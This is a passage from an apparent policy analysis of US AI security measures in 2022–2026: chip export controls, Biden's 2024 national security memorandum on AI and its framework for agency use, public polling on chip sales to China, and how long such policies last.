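The White House answered that it had spent ten months discussing the policy with companies, members of Congress from both parties and foreign governments. BIS described a year of work with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. It did not name the Treasury, which had argued hardest against the 2022 controls, as a partner. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) also attributes the rule to "a broad interagency process". The public had some warning too, because the new system built on a rule BIS had published in October 2024 that let foreign data centres apply for approved status.

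Finkle was right that Congress had not approved the rule, but the export law did not require it to. His charge of secrecy is fair if he meant that BIS published no draft. The White House described talks with companies but did not claim to have shown them the caps or the list of countries, so executives could have attended many meetings without learning which sales would be legal.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did give companies until May 15, 2025, to comply, so that they could study the rule and comment on it first. It logged 67 comments. The delay was more generous than in 2022, but it makes the lack of a draft harder to justify. If BIS could safely give four months' notice in January, it could probably have published a draft the previous autumn. The most likely reason it did not is that a draft would have left the final decision to the next president. In May, before companies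 had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was dropping the rule.

### Congress, evasion or the officials themselves

Republicans in Congress wanted tighter controls throughout this period. In 2023 Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of BIS. According to The Wire China, it accused the bureau of "too often" putting the commercial interests of individual companies "before national security".

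That criticism matches what NSC officials thought of Commerce, and it probably helped them in arguments inside the government. But the contents of the new rules are hard to trace to Congress. Officials were already planning annual updates in 2022, and the committee's review came out in December 2023, after the main update. Congressional staff told the Carnegie Endowment that the administration paid too little attention to their views, and some said it was too secretive about its China strategy. Congress had more influence in discouraging officials from loosening the rules. Tightening them would anger Nvidia, but an official who loosened them could expect a hostile hearing.

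Evidence that Chinese companies were getting around the controls explains much more of the 2023 and December 2024 rules. BIS wrote specific provisions to address the A800, the foreign subsidiaries and the track between SMIC's factories. Much of the avoidance was legal, but there was also smuggling. CSIS cites investigations that found bulk orders worth more than $100 million, some of them for complete servers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which is hard to reconcile with those findings.

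Evasion is a weaker explanation for the AI Diffusion Rule. Officials feared that China was getting chips through the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and BIS again cited purchases by Chinese subsidiaries. These were good reasons to check buyers in the countries concerned, but they do not explain why the rule capped chip exports to Portugal or required American companies to keep half their computing power in the United States.

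The officials' own theory better explains those provisions. If the total amount of compute determines who has the best AI, a limit on individual chips is never enough, because a buyer can always combine more of them. Anyone who accepts this will want to control density, then memory, and finally the size of every large cluster. A former official described the aim to the Carnegie Endowment as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers", which Congress had not asked for.

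Nvidia built the H20 chip for China, but the Biden administration left it on sale and spent its last year in office on a worldwide system of controls. This is the main evidence against seeing the controls as steady bureaucratic expansion, because officials who wanted control for its own sake would have restricted the H20 first.

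## The 2024 national security memorandum on AI

While BIS was preparing the AI Diffusion Rule, the NSC staff was drafting a policy for how the government itself should test, buy and use AI. President Biden signed it on October 24, 2024, as National Security Memorandum 25, or NSM-25. He had publicly ordered it a year earlier, so civil liberties groups had time to tell the White House what they wanted in it. The White House did not publish a draft, however.

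### What a national security memorandum can do

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to officials in the executive branch. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) begins with a list of the people who must carry it out, including the secretaries of state, defense, commerce and energy, the heads of the intelligence agencies and several White House advisers. These officials have to follow it because they work for the president, but companies have no legal duty to.

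A statute can bind everyone in the country, and an agency can use powers from that statute to issue regulations, as BIS did with the chip rules. An exporter who deliberately breaks those rules can go to prison. A memorandum, by contrast, cannot give a department new legal powers or more money. NSM-25 states both limits and adds that nobody can enforce it in court. A later president can replace such a memorandum by signing another, as President Trump did in June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

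A memorandum can still affect companies because it changes how agencies use their existing powers. For example, Biden directed the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to an AI company's training methods or model weights.

### From the executive order to the signing

The memorandum originated in section 4.8 of Biden's October 30, 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023). The order gave the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Bruce Reed, 270 days to run an interagency process and submit a proposed memorandum. The memorandum had to set out how security agencies should adopt AI while managing the risks to people's rights and safety, and to direct work against hostile uses of AI by foreign powers.

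The White House budget office issued general rules for federal agencies' use of AI in March 2024. The rules exempted "national security systems", which are the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military and similar work, so a separate document was necessary to cover them.

The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported that agencies had finished all of the order's 270-day tasks on schedule. Senior staff briefed Biden on AI and national security the same day, according to a White House readout (2024).

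Biden signed the memorandum 90 days after the deadline for submitting a proposal. This is consistent with the claim that officials met that deadline, because the order set no date for signing. But the White House published neither the proposal nor the date Biden received it, so outsiders cannot tell what changed over the summer.

The available evidence suggests that security staff wrote the memorandum. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) thanked colleagues from the NSC, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies for producing it. Government lawyers worked with them on legal questions.

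Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, discussed the drafting of the memorandum at a December event that appears in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). A panellist said the memorandum seemed to come from a different administration than the executive order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper on protecting the public from harmful AI. Buchanan replied that "the same people" had written all of them. That can be only partly true, because he also credited the blueprint to Alondra Nelson and her team at the White House science office.

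### Whom officials consulted

The executive order required public consultation on some subjects, but not in Section 4.8, which covered the memorandum. Section 4.6 required the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics and civil society about models whose weights anyone can download, and the department received hundreds of comments.

Sullivan said he had talked about AI with scientists, company heads, engineers and civil society advocates over four years, but he did not say that any of them had commented on a draft of the memorandum. The clearest case of consultation on a subject in the memorandum is a meeting in September 2024. Buchanan said that Sullivan and two other senior White House officials met the heads of AI companies, along with chip companies, data-centre builders and electricity utilities, to discuss what was delaying construction. He said they held the meeting then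 because they knew the memorandum was coming.

Civil liberties groups put their case to Sullivan and Reed in a July 2024 letter, which the Brennan Center (2024) published. It was signed by three individuals and 12 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and Public Citizen. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation that also signed, announced the letter three days before the deadline for the proposal. When officials presented the memorandum in October, they did not mention the letter or any meeting with these groups about surveillance or watchlists.

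The memorandum also has a classified annex. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), an official said that the annex mainly concerns threats from adversaries. Agencies must report to the president on the tasks the annex gives them, but those tasks are not public.

Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, written during the drafting, criticised this approach to secrecy. It noted that intelligence agencies had promised to be more open after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of their surveillance in 2013. It argued that officials can have good reasons to hide how a particular system works but could still publish the general rules and the legal reasoning behind them. The White House largely did this for the rules. Most of the memorandum is public, as is the accompanying framework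 of rules for agencies.

### The three aims

The first aim was for the United States to lead the world in developing safe and secure AI. Biden made bringing foreign AI experts into the country a security priority. He told officials to speed up their visas, as well as permits for data centres and power plants. Sullivan said the country needed to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years or risk falling behind.

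This part also dealt with foreign spying on AI companies. Sullivan said the memorandum made foreign threats to the AI industry a top intelligence priority. The public text only requires the NSC staff and the director of national intelligence to review intelligence priorities and recommend changes within 90 days, so the ranking may appear in the annex.

The second aim was for the military and intelligence agencies to use AI more. Sullivan warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage if a rival put its own models to use faster. Another reason, according to Buchanan, was that private companies had paid for the new AI models and the government had little control over what they released. By contrast, the Pentagon had paid for much of the early work on nuclear technology, space and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could influence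 them.

The memorandum gave the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies 30 days to set up a group to work out how to buy AI more easily, including from companies with no experience of government contracts. The group had 210 days to propose changes to the purchasing rules.

The memorandum assigned much less work on its third aim, international rules. It gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting common standards on AI, including advice on how to deal with competitors. The administration already had some agreements to build on. More than 50 countries had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks.

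AIP pointed out that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after Biden left office. He left 88 days after signing it, so even the 90-day tasks were not due until two days into Trump's term. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the executive order that produced the memorandum. Buchanan still expected "far more continuity than not", because he did not think the main ideas were partisan.

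### Testing models before release

The most important provisions for AI risk concern testing "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Biden made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for the companies that build these models. The institute was a small body inside the Commerce Department with no regulatory powers, and the Trump administration later changed its mission.

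The institute would run unclassified tests, and other agencies would run tests that required secret information. The memorandum sets most deadlines as a number of days from signing, which gives these dates:

| Risk | Responsible agencies | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, in unclassified tests | AI Safety Institute | Seek to test at least two frontier models before release | April 22, 2025 |
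| Cyberattacks, in classified tests | National Security Agency | Be able to test models rapidly | February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Seek to be able to test models rapidly | February 21, 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department | Complete first evaluations of a frontier model | April 22, 2025 |
| Chemical and biological, in classified tests | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Plan future tests | May 22, 2025 |
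| Chemical and biological, in classified tests | Energy Department | Start a pilot project | July 21, 2025 |

The memorandum divided testing among agencies according to what each one knows. To judge whether a chatbot has given useful advice on building a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know the correct answer, which is secret. The Energy Department has staff who know the answer, so it led all testing of AI for nuclear risks, including the unclassified part.

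Work on biological and chemical weapons was due later, although the 2023 order had paid particular attention to biological weapons. The memorandum noted that other countries might mistake such tests for work on new weapons, and it told the agencies to plan for this.

Besides weapons, the institute's own tests had to cover whether a model could carry out malicious actions on its own or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The institute also had to advise developers on misuse such as harassment and impersonation. The memorandum's definition of AI safety includes accidents and unintended behaviour as well as deliberate misuse.

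Testing would begin when a company agreed to share a model before its release. The institute would examine the model, and other agencies would send the institute the results of their own evaluations within 30 days of finishing them. If officials concluded that the model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the company and might recommend changes, but the company could still release the model.

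OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed agreements with the institute, and by December 2024 it had examined an OpenAI system released days before Buchanan spoke. Buchanan said employees at AI companies welcomed the help because they knew little about subjects, such as biology, that government scientists had studied for decades.

A voluntary system works well with companies that want such help but is less useful with a company that expects a bad result, since it can decline the test. On the press call, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' safety commitments binding. An official answered that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about the government's own commitments.

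The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, described the memorandum as progress but wanted compulsory safety requirements. Biden could not have created these through a memorandum alone. He would have needed a new statute or an existing one that officials could apply to AI models.

### What agencies could do with AI

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) came out the same day as the memorandum and contains the detailed rules for agencies using AI in national security systems. It bans some uses and allows other risky ones if the agency follows a set of safeguards.

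Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise constitutional rights, or to work out someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone. AI may not make the final decision on a person's immigration status. Agencies may not remove human control from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

Several of the bans add little to existing law. For instance, agencies may not use AI to "unlawfully" suppress free speech or disadvantage people because of their race, which was already illegal. The ban on using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike applies only when the agency has not tested the system rigorously or has no trained person overseeing it, so it is more like a safety requirement than an outright ban.

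"High-impact" uses are legal but need safeguards. They include identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate Pentagon directive. When a reporter on the press call asked about banning them, officials did not commit to a ban and pointed to that directive and the international declaration on military AI.

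An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for up to a year, and may renew the waiver, if the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights, unacceptably impede critical operations, or gravely damage national security. The officer must explain the decision in writing and report it to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. The officer cannot use a waiver to permit a banned use.

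### An asylum application under the framework

If the Department of Homeland Security wanted software that compares asylum applications with intelligence records and gives each applicant a security score, it would first have to decide whether the software was part of a national security system. Software that isn't part of one falls under the civilian rules. Just Security complained that the definition of a national security system was so broad and unclear that agencies might use it to avoid those rules, and named immigration enforcement as an area it could cover.

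If the framework applies, it bars the department from letting the software reject applicants automatically. The department may give the score to an officer who then decides, but this use still counts as high-impact because the score can significantly influence the result.

The department must then weigh the expected benefits against the risks, check the quality of the data and test the software in realistic conditions. Where feasible, someone outside the development team must also evaluate it. If the software wrongly flags 2 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 6 percent from another, the department must look for the cause and reduce the difference. It must also train its officers not to trust the score too readily. Agencies had until April 22, 2025, to start following these practices.

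Suppose the number of applicants rises suddenly and full testing would take months. The chief AI officer could decide that waiting would seriously disrupt the department's work and waive the testing requirement for a year. The department would publish its total number of waivers each year. Its privacy and civil liberties officers would describe each waiver in their own report, but could leave out anything that might expose intelligence sources and methods.

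The framework does not require the department to tell the applicant about the score. But if an agency uses AI to help decide whether to dismiss a federal employee, it must notify the employee and, where practicable, let a human reconsider the decision.

The officer's judgement is the hardest part to enforce. An officer with a long queue of cases may accept every score, and the department could still report that a human had made each decision. Training and regular reviews might catch this, but the department would run both. The chief AI officer's duties can also conflict, since they include both promoting AI within the agency and deciding when to waive its safeguards.

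### How people judged it

In their July letter, civil liberties groups asked for the civilian rules to serve as a minimum. The framework includes many similar practices, such as testing, impact assessments and checks for bias. The groups also asked for waivers to be time-limited and granted only in cases of strict necessity. The White House limited waivers to one year but allowed renewals, and it permitted them for an "unacceptable impediment" to operations, which is an easier standard to meet than strict necessity.

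The groups also wanted bans or heavy restrictions on AI for mass surveillance, target selection, emotion recognition, risk scoring and immigration enforcement. The White House banned most emotion recognition, but on immigration it banned only final decisions by AI. It left much of the rest to the high-impact rules.

They got the least of what they asked for on outside oversight. In their letter, they said the security agencies should not be able to "grade" their own homework, and asked for a stronger independent board or a new one. Under the framework, officials inside each agency do most of the checking. Agencies send their yearly lists of high-impact uses to the national security adviser but do not have to publish them.

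The military news outlet Breaking Defense (2024) described the policy as regulating sensitive uses of AI rather than banning them, without slowing the technology race with China. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who interviewed Buchanan at the December event, called the memorandum remarkable and compared it to NSC-68, the 1950 paper that shaped American strategy in the early Cold War. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*.

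The administration argued that safeguards would speed up the use of AI. Officials on the press call said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the rules allow. Sullivan and Buchanan both cited early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster.

The argument is plausible for a cautious agency whose lawyers block anything unfamiliar. It is less convincing for an agency that was already willing to go ahead, since impact assessments and independent reviews take time. The railway example also fits poorly with the administration's voluntary approach to companies, because in 1893 Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory on trains that crossed state lines.

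### How it differed from the chip controls

Some of the people behind NSM-25, including Buchanan, had also worked on the chip controls. At the December event, Allen told Buchanan that reading the memorandum had helped him make much more sense of the October 2022 controls, because it stated a belief in computing power that the regulation had left implicit. Allen thought officials could have persuaded allies more easily if they had explained this in 2022. Buchanan answered that Sullivan had already explained it in a speech that September, and that nobody should expect an explanation from a dense export regulation.

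The public had far more warning of the memorandum than of the chip controls. Anyone who read the executive order knew a year in advance that a memorandum was coming, what it would cover and which officials were responsible. Companies also had less to fear from NSM-25, because it mostly gave instructions to government departments.

This also weakens the case for keeping the draft private. The danger of stockpiling had justified secrecy in 2022, but a rule on how Homeland Security may use a risk score posed no such danger. Officials could have kept the annex secret and published the rest. The White House budget office had already published a draft of the civilian rules for comment in November 2023.

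The early notice let organised groups take part, which hardly happened with the chip controls. Civil liberties groups wrote to ask for limits on what the security agencies could do under the memorandum, but Biden had already ordered it, and the groups had not campaigned for one.

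## What the public wanted, and whether it mattered

Well before October 2022, most Americans told pollsters that US companies should not sell sensitive technology to China. Few seem to have thought much about the issue, and there is no sign that any group outside the government campaigned for a ban on AI chips. By 2026, think tanks and advocacy groups were paying for polls on chip exports and promoting tighter controls.

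### Opinion before the controls

The most relevant survey question came from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation that has surveyed Americans on foreign policy since 1974. In July 2020, 74 percent of the public favoured prohibiting American companies from selling "sensitive high-tech products" to China. So did 81 percent of international relations scholars. According to CSIS, public support was 85 percent among Republicans, 74 percent among independents and 67 percent among Democrats.

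When the council asked again in March 2021, 71 percent of 1,019 adults agreed, according to Kafura's *Americans and US-China Trade Relations*. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, the Korea Foundation and the Nakasone Peace Institute funded that survey.

These majorities are large partly because of how the question was worded. The word "sensitive" suggests that the product is dangerous, so a respondent might have pictured missile parts. The question did not mention AI or the cost to American companies. Pollsters who asked about chips by name were sometimes asking about a different policy. Morning Consult's *Regardless of Political Leaning, at Least 3 in 5 Voters Back Government Help* concerned subsidies for American factories.

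In May 2022 Morning Consult also asked voters how far export limits should go. *Voters Approve of U.S.-E.U. Trade and Tech Council's Efforts* reports that they had "little appetite for total bans" on exporting critical technologies but strongly supported partial bans where the foreign company was a known or suspected security risk. This position is close to what CSET and NSCAI had recommended for chips, whereas BIS presumed denial for every Chinese buyer. But the October rule covered only a few products, so a voter who rejected a ban on all critical technologies might have accepted it.

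These answers may simply reflect dislike of China, which was common. In the council's July 2021 survey of 2,086 adults, 61 percent called China a rival or an adversary, and 58 percent said that trade with it weakened American security, up from 38 percent in 2019.

But people seem to have treated technology separately from trade and scientific exchange. *Republicans and Democrats Split on China Policy*, by Kafura and Smeltz, reports that 53 percent of Democrats opposed large cuts in trade with China in 2021 and 59 percent opposed restricting scientific exchange. Yet most Democrats had favoured the technology ban a year earlier.

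Later surveys are consistent with this. Pew Research Center's *Negative Views of China Have Softened Slightly Among Americans* (2025), a survey of 3,605 adults, found that fewer people considered China an enemy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026) reported that support for broad cuts in trade fell from 57 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in March 2026. Support for the technology ban fell only from 71 to 69 percent over the same period, a difference well within the margin of error.

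### How many people had noticed

Pollsters do not seem to have asked how many people had heard of the October 2022 controls, so the evidence on awareness is indirect. The Economist/YouGov (2022) surveyed 1,500 adults from September 3 to 6, days after Nvidia disclosed that it could no longer sell its best chips to China. They asked what people had heard about China's relations with Taiwan, with Hong Kong and with Russia and Iran, its treatment of the Uyghurs and its COVID-19 lockdowns, but not about chips. They also asked how important 15 issues were, including foreign policy and national security, but not China or technology. These choices show what pollsters expected people to care about, which may differ from what people did care about.

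The CHIPS Act is a more direct comparison. Biden signed this $280 billion law in August 2022 and promoted it heavily. A year later, *The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 Ten Months In* (Kleinberg, 2023) found that only about a quarter of respondents had heard at least some news about the law. It is unlikely that more people had heard of an export regulation full of technical thresholds.

Americans pay fairly little attention to China even when US-China relations are in the news. *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro, 2026) reports that 42 percent of Americans followed news about US-China relations at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy.

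In April 2025, the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they approved of restricting China's access to "critical technologies, such as AI", with the option to neither approve nor disapprove. In *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided*, 44 percent chose that option, 40 percent approved and 17 percent disapproved, which suggests that many people have no settled view.

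Among those who took a side, about 70 percent approved (40 out of 57), nearly the same share as in the Chicago Council's surveys. The questions differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. But it suggests that the Council's figure includes many people who would rather have given no opinion.

Voters therefore tended to approve of the general idea in 2022 without making it a priority.

### Polls on selling chips to China

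By 2026 pollsters were asking about AI chips directly, often for organisations that had a position on the issue. American Compass, a conservative think tank, hired YouGov for its *AI and China Survey* (2026) and also published a plan for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that studies advanced AI, ran a poll on three bills before Congress, and its director welcomed the results in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026). The Chicago Council, which polled with the public radio network NPR, has no comparable campaign.

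| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, April 2025 | 1,000 adults | Approve of restricting China's access to critical technologies? | 40% yes, 17% no, 44% neither |
| Chicago Council, March 2026 | 1,025 adults | Prohibit sales of sensitive high-tech products to China? | 69% in favour |
| American Compass, May 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Sell China all AI chips, only less advanced ones, or none? | 9% all, 33% less advanced, 58% none |
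| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | Make chip exporters add checks and report signs of diversion (Chip Security Act)? | 60% support, 15% oppose |

American Compass gave respondents arguments on both sides and then offered a compromise of selling chips a year or two behind the best. Only a third chose the compromise, which resembled the Trump administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200. The AI Policy Institute's questions were less balanced. When it asked about the MATCH Act, which would make companies in allied countries follow American rules on chipmaking equipment, it described the bill's purpose but gave no argument against it, and 23 percent of respondents were still not sure.

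The American Compass poll also asked people who opposed at least some sales which argument for restrictions they found most convincing. The most common answer was that AI is dangerous, especially under an authoritarian government. Fewer said that the United States should build the biggest possible lead, the reason Sullivan gave publicly in 2022.

Two polls published in 2025 found that most respondents were concerned about China leading in AI, but that concern alone does not show that they wanted chip restrictions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), funded from RAND's own income and donations, reported that 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated their concern at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI were no more worried, so RAND concluded that the concern came from views of China in general. *National Tracking Poll* (2025),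 from TechNet, a lobbying group for technology companies, found similar concern among 69 percent of 1,978 registered voters. TechNet presented this result alongside support for a single national AI policy, which is a separate issue from chip restrictions.

People who favour restrictions may also doubt that they work. In Verasight's *Two-thirds of Americans say U.S. tech sanctions are ineffective or counterproductive*, 65 percent of respondents said that technology export controls either fail to stop the targeted firms from developing dual-use technology or encourage them to develop their own.

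### Did support follow the policy?

Public support for a technology ban came before the October 2022 controls and did not rise after them, which is fairly strong evidence that Biden's officials did not create it. Earlier leaders may have, though. By July 2020 the Trump administration had been restricting Huawei for more than a year, and politicians in both parties were calling China a threat. The Chicago Council's results begin too late to show whether voters held this view before their leaders did.

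Trump loosened controls in January 2026 by allowing H200 sales, yet 87 percent of Republicans still favoured the technology ban that March, slightly more than in 2020. Democratic support was 61 percent, six points lower than in 2020. If people were simply following their party's leader, Republican support should have fallen. Many Republicans may not have heard about the H200 decision, which would fit the evidence on public attention, or may not have connected Nvidia's chips with the phrase "sensitive high-tech products".

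### Who campaigned, and when

Organised groups lobbied on China before October 2022, but mostly about issues other than AI. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers, polled voters that spring. Its *National Tracking Poll #2203208* (2022) opened with a question about tariffs, and its *National Tracking Poll #2204144* (2022) opened with one about the rule that let parcels worth up to $800 enter the country duty-free. Domestic producers lose sales to cheap imports, but they had no such reason to care whether Chinese companies could buy American GPUs.

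The most active private advocate on technology was Eric Schmidt, who had chaired NSCAI. In the foreword to Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (April 2022), he wrote that he was still pressing for major legislation and had launched the Special Competitive Studies Project to develop further policies. The bills he named included large subsidies for American chipmaking, and NSCAI had warned against sweeping controls on chips. Bateman, who wrote the report, acknowledges that Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, helped pay for it. This was organised pressure from outside the government, but it came from one wealthy man and a circle of specialists.

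In a Brookings survey of technology executives during Biden's presidency, 62 percent expected more restrictions on high-tech exports and fewer than 5 percent expected a broad loosening. Nvidia and the chip-equipment makers lobbied to limit the controls, and companies could comment on the rule only after BIS had issued it.

Groups that wanted tighter controls became much more visible once the policy existed and a president had begun to loosen it. Congress considered Republican proposals to make chipmakers offer AI chips to American companies before selling them to China. Nvidia, which could make as much as $50 billion in a year from sales to China, portrayed the proposals as left-wing paranoia about AI. By mid-2026 the conservative group American Compass was arguing for a complete ban. In November Common Dreams' *New Poll* (2026), a press release on a progressive news site, reported that voters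 wanted to pause Nvidia's sales to China and supported investigations of the company, its chief executive and Trump.

In politics, regulation often comes before the campaigns to defend it. A regulation creates new winners and losers, and it gives campaigners something specific to defend. In 2021, a group that wanted to keep AI chips from China would have had to explain to its donors why the issue mattered. Five years later, it could point to a specific chip, a famous company and a presidential decision.

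### Who shapes foreign policy

Political scientists have long studied the gap between officials and the public. In *A Disconnect Between Foreign Policymakers and the Public?*, Page and Jacobs found many substantial disagreements between the two over 30 years, and these did not tend to narrow.

In 2005 the same two researchers had published a test of who influences foreign policy most. They used three decades of surveys of the foreign policy preferences of officials, the general public and several kinds of elite, including business leaders, labour leaders and experts. They calculated how well each group's preferences accounted for those of officials, allowing for the preferences of the other groups. They compared opinions held at the same time, and also tested whether a group's earlier views predicted what officials thought later.

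In the results, business leaders with international interests had the strongest and most consistent influence. Experts came second, although business may have influenced the experts. Labour had a smaller effect, and the public had considerably less influence, except under particular conditions. The results broadly held for economic, military and diplomatic issues, with some differences between the House, the Senate and the executive branch.

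This ranking has limitations. The study explains what officials said they preferred, which is not always what the government did. Officials, executives and experts often have similar educations and read the same news, so they may agree without one persuading another. The delayed comparison reduces that problem but cannot remove it. Such statistics may also miss proposals that officials never make because they expect voters to hate them.

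On a rival view, voters have influence even when they are silent, because officials don't make proposals they expect voters to punish. *Foreign policy and the electoral connection* (Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues, 2006) reviews research on the link between foreign policy and elections. An elected president can know, without hearing from voters, that some decisions would lose votes if an opponent publicised them. If officials correctly anticipate this and avoid those decisions, voters have no reason to complain, and their silence looks like indifference even though they influenced the policy.

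The October 2022 controls don't fit either account neatly. Experts drove the policy, which is consistent with the 2005 study, but Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from the chip ban, opposed it without success. One could defend the study on the grounds that it describes an average over hundreds of questions, and Nvidia is one company. Businesses in general had no strong reason to defend Nvidia's sales.

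Former officials' accounts of the 2021 and 2022 arguments often mention allies, supply chains and lost revenue, but hardly mention voters. This is weak evidence that officials didn't consider how voters would react, since nobody needs to discuss a risk that everyone considers small. In May 2022 Morning Consult had told companies that the administration could act alone on China because voters strongly supported such measures, and the White House could have seen that too. Officials could probably expect little punishment from voters for being tough on China, but voters had not asked them to target AI chips.

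The two theories are easier to tell apart when the public and business disagree. If officials anticipate how voters will react, they should avoid a widely disliked policy even when business wants it, especially near an election. The H200 decision came in an election year, and Nvidia was in favour while most of the public was apparently against. Trump sided with Nvidia, which fits the business explanation better.

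Even this case is ambiguous. When American Compass asked what Trump should seek at his meeting with Xi Jinping in May 2026, 66 percent wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation and 12 percent wanted a hard line. A president who read the whole poll could have found support for either course, and could reasonably have guessed that few people would base their vote on chip policy. Internal White House polling or memos on how many votes each option could lose would be much better evidence.

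### Is low attention a democratic fault?

The best defence of what officials did in 2022 is that voters in a democracy delegate such decisions to a president they elect, who answers for the results. Voters cannot study every regulation, and nobody expects them to have an opinion on how many operations per second a chip should perform. Congress had passed the statute, most people already supported the general aim, and a public campaign would have given Chinese buyers warning to stock up. On this view, low attention is normal for a technical security policy and may even reflect trust in the government to handle it.

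Page and Jacobs mention observers who go further and doubt that the public can make sensible foreign policy decisions at all. The defence does not depend on that claim, which the polls do little to support. Respondents distinguished technology from ordinary trade, and partial bans from total ones, roughly as specialists did.

Page and Jacobs regard persistent gaps between officials and the public as a serious problem for democratic values. Applied to the chip controls, the best version of their criticism is that voters can judge the main choices without technical knowledge. Officials had to decide how much conflict with China to risk, and whether to cut off civilian buyers in order to stop military ones. They also cannot treat the public's low attention as consent, because they kept the plan quiet.

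Delegation also works only if voters can find out afterwards what officials did and why. The October 2022 rule mostly meets that condition, because BIS published it with reasons and a presidential election followed two years later. The AI Diffusion Rule is harder to defend, because BIS issued it after the election and could not cite a comparable public majority for limiting chip sales to friendly countries such as Portugal. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic does not meet the condition, since the government published neither the order nor its evidence.

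The argument based on low public attention is also getting weaker, because the public now has strong views about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, September 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

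Competition with China divides people who fear AI. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarises a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents split over whether the United States should slow down to reduce that risk if that might mean falling behind China. Trump voters were especially likely to give high priority to keeping the lead.

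## Whether security policies on AI last

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. He kept the chip rules of 2022 and 2023, although he could have dropped them just as easily. Over the next 22 months, his administration banned the sale of one Nvidia chip to China, then allowed it, and also approved the sale of much better chips. After a spy scandal in November 2026, it issued a strict new rule on Chinese companies that use American chips abroad.

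### What a policy needs in order to last

After the people who made a policy have left, its legal status may not match its practical effect. An agency can leave a rule in the federal code but announce that it will not enforce it. A president can cancel a directive and then sign another that orders much the same thing.

Permanent agencies help security policies on AI last, as do both parties' distrust of China and an export law that never expires. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and BIS keep most of their staff after an election, and officials have to write a new regulation to repeal an old one.

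But a president can lift controls with the same standing power used to impose them. No statute requires him to keep AI chips from China, so he can legally approve a sale, and few organised groups were ready to complain if he did.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied a similar problem in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), which follows American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress abolished the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines then spent heavily on hubs and fleets that made sense only in an open market, so restoring regulation would have been very expensive. The tax reform of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but Congress gradually put many of them back. The reform had left the committees that grant tax breaks as powerful as before and had given few people a reason to organise in its defence.

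Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it breaks up the arrangements that worked against it and leads people to invest in the new ones. The chip controls did little of either. Commerce still issued the licences, and the costs fell on a handful of companies with good lobbyists, while any benefit was spread across the country. Patashnik's cases also began with a vote in Congress, which the chip controls never had. His theory would predict gradual erosion, which is roughly what happened in the first year and a half of Trump's term.

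### From banning the H20 to selling the H200

The officials best placed to resist weakening the chip controls were on the NSC staff, which Trump had cut by more than two-thirds by June 2025. The staff's regular meetings, which had given supporters of the controls a way to press Commerce, had also stopped. Chip policy then depended more on who could see the president.

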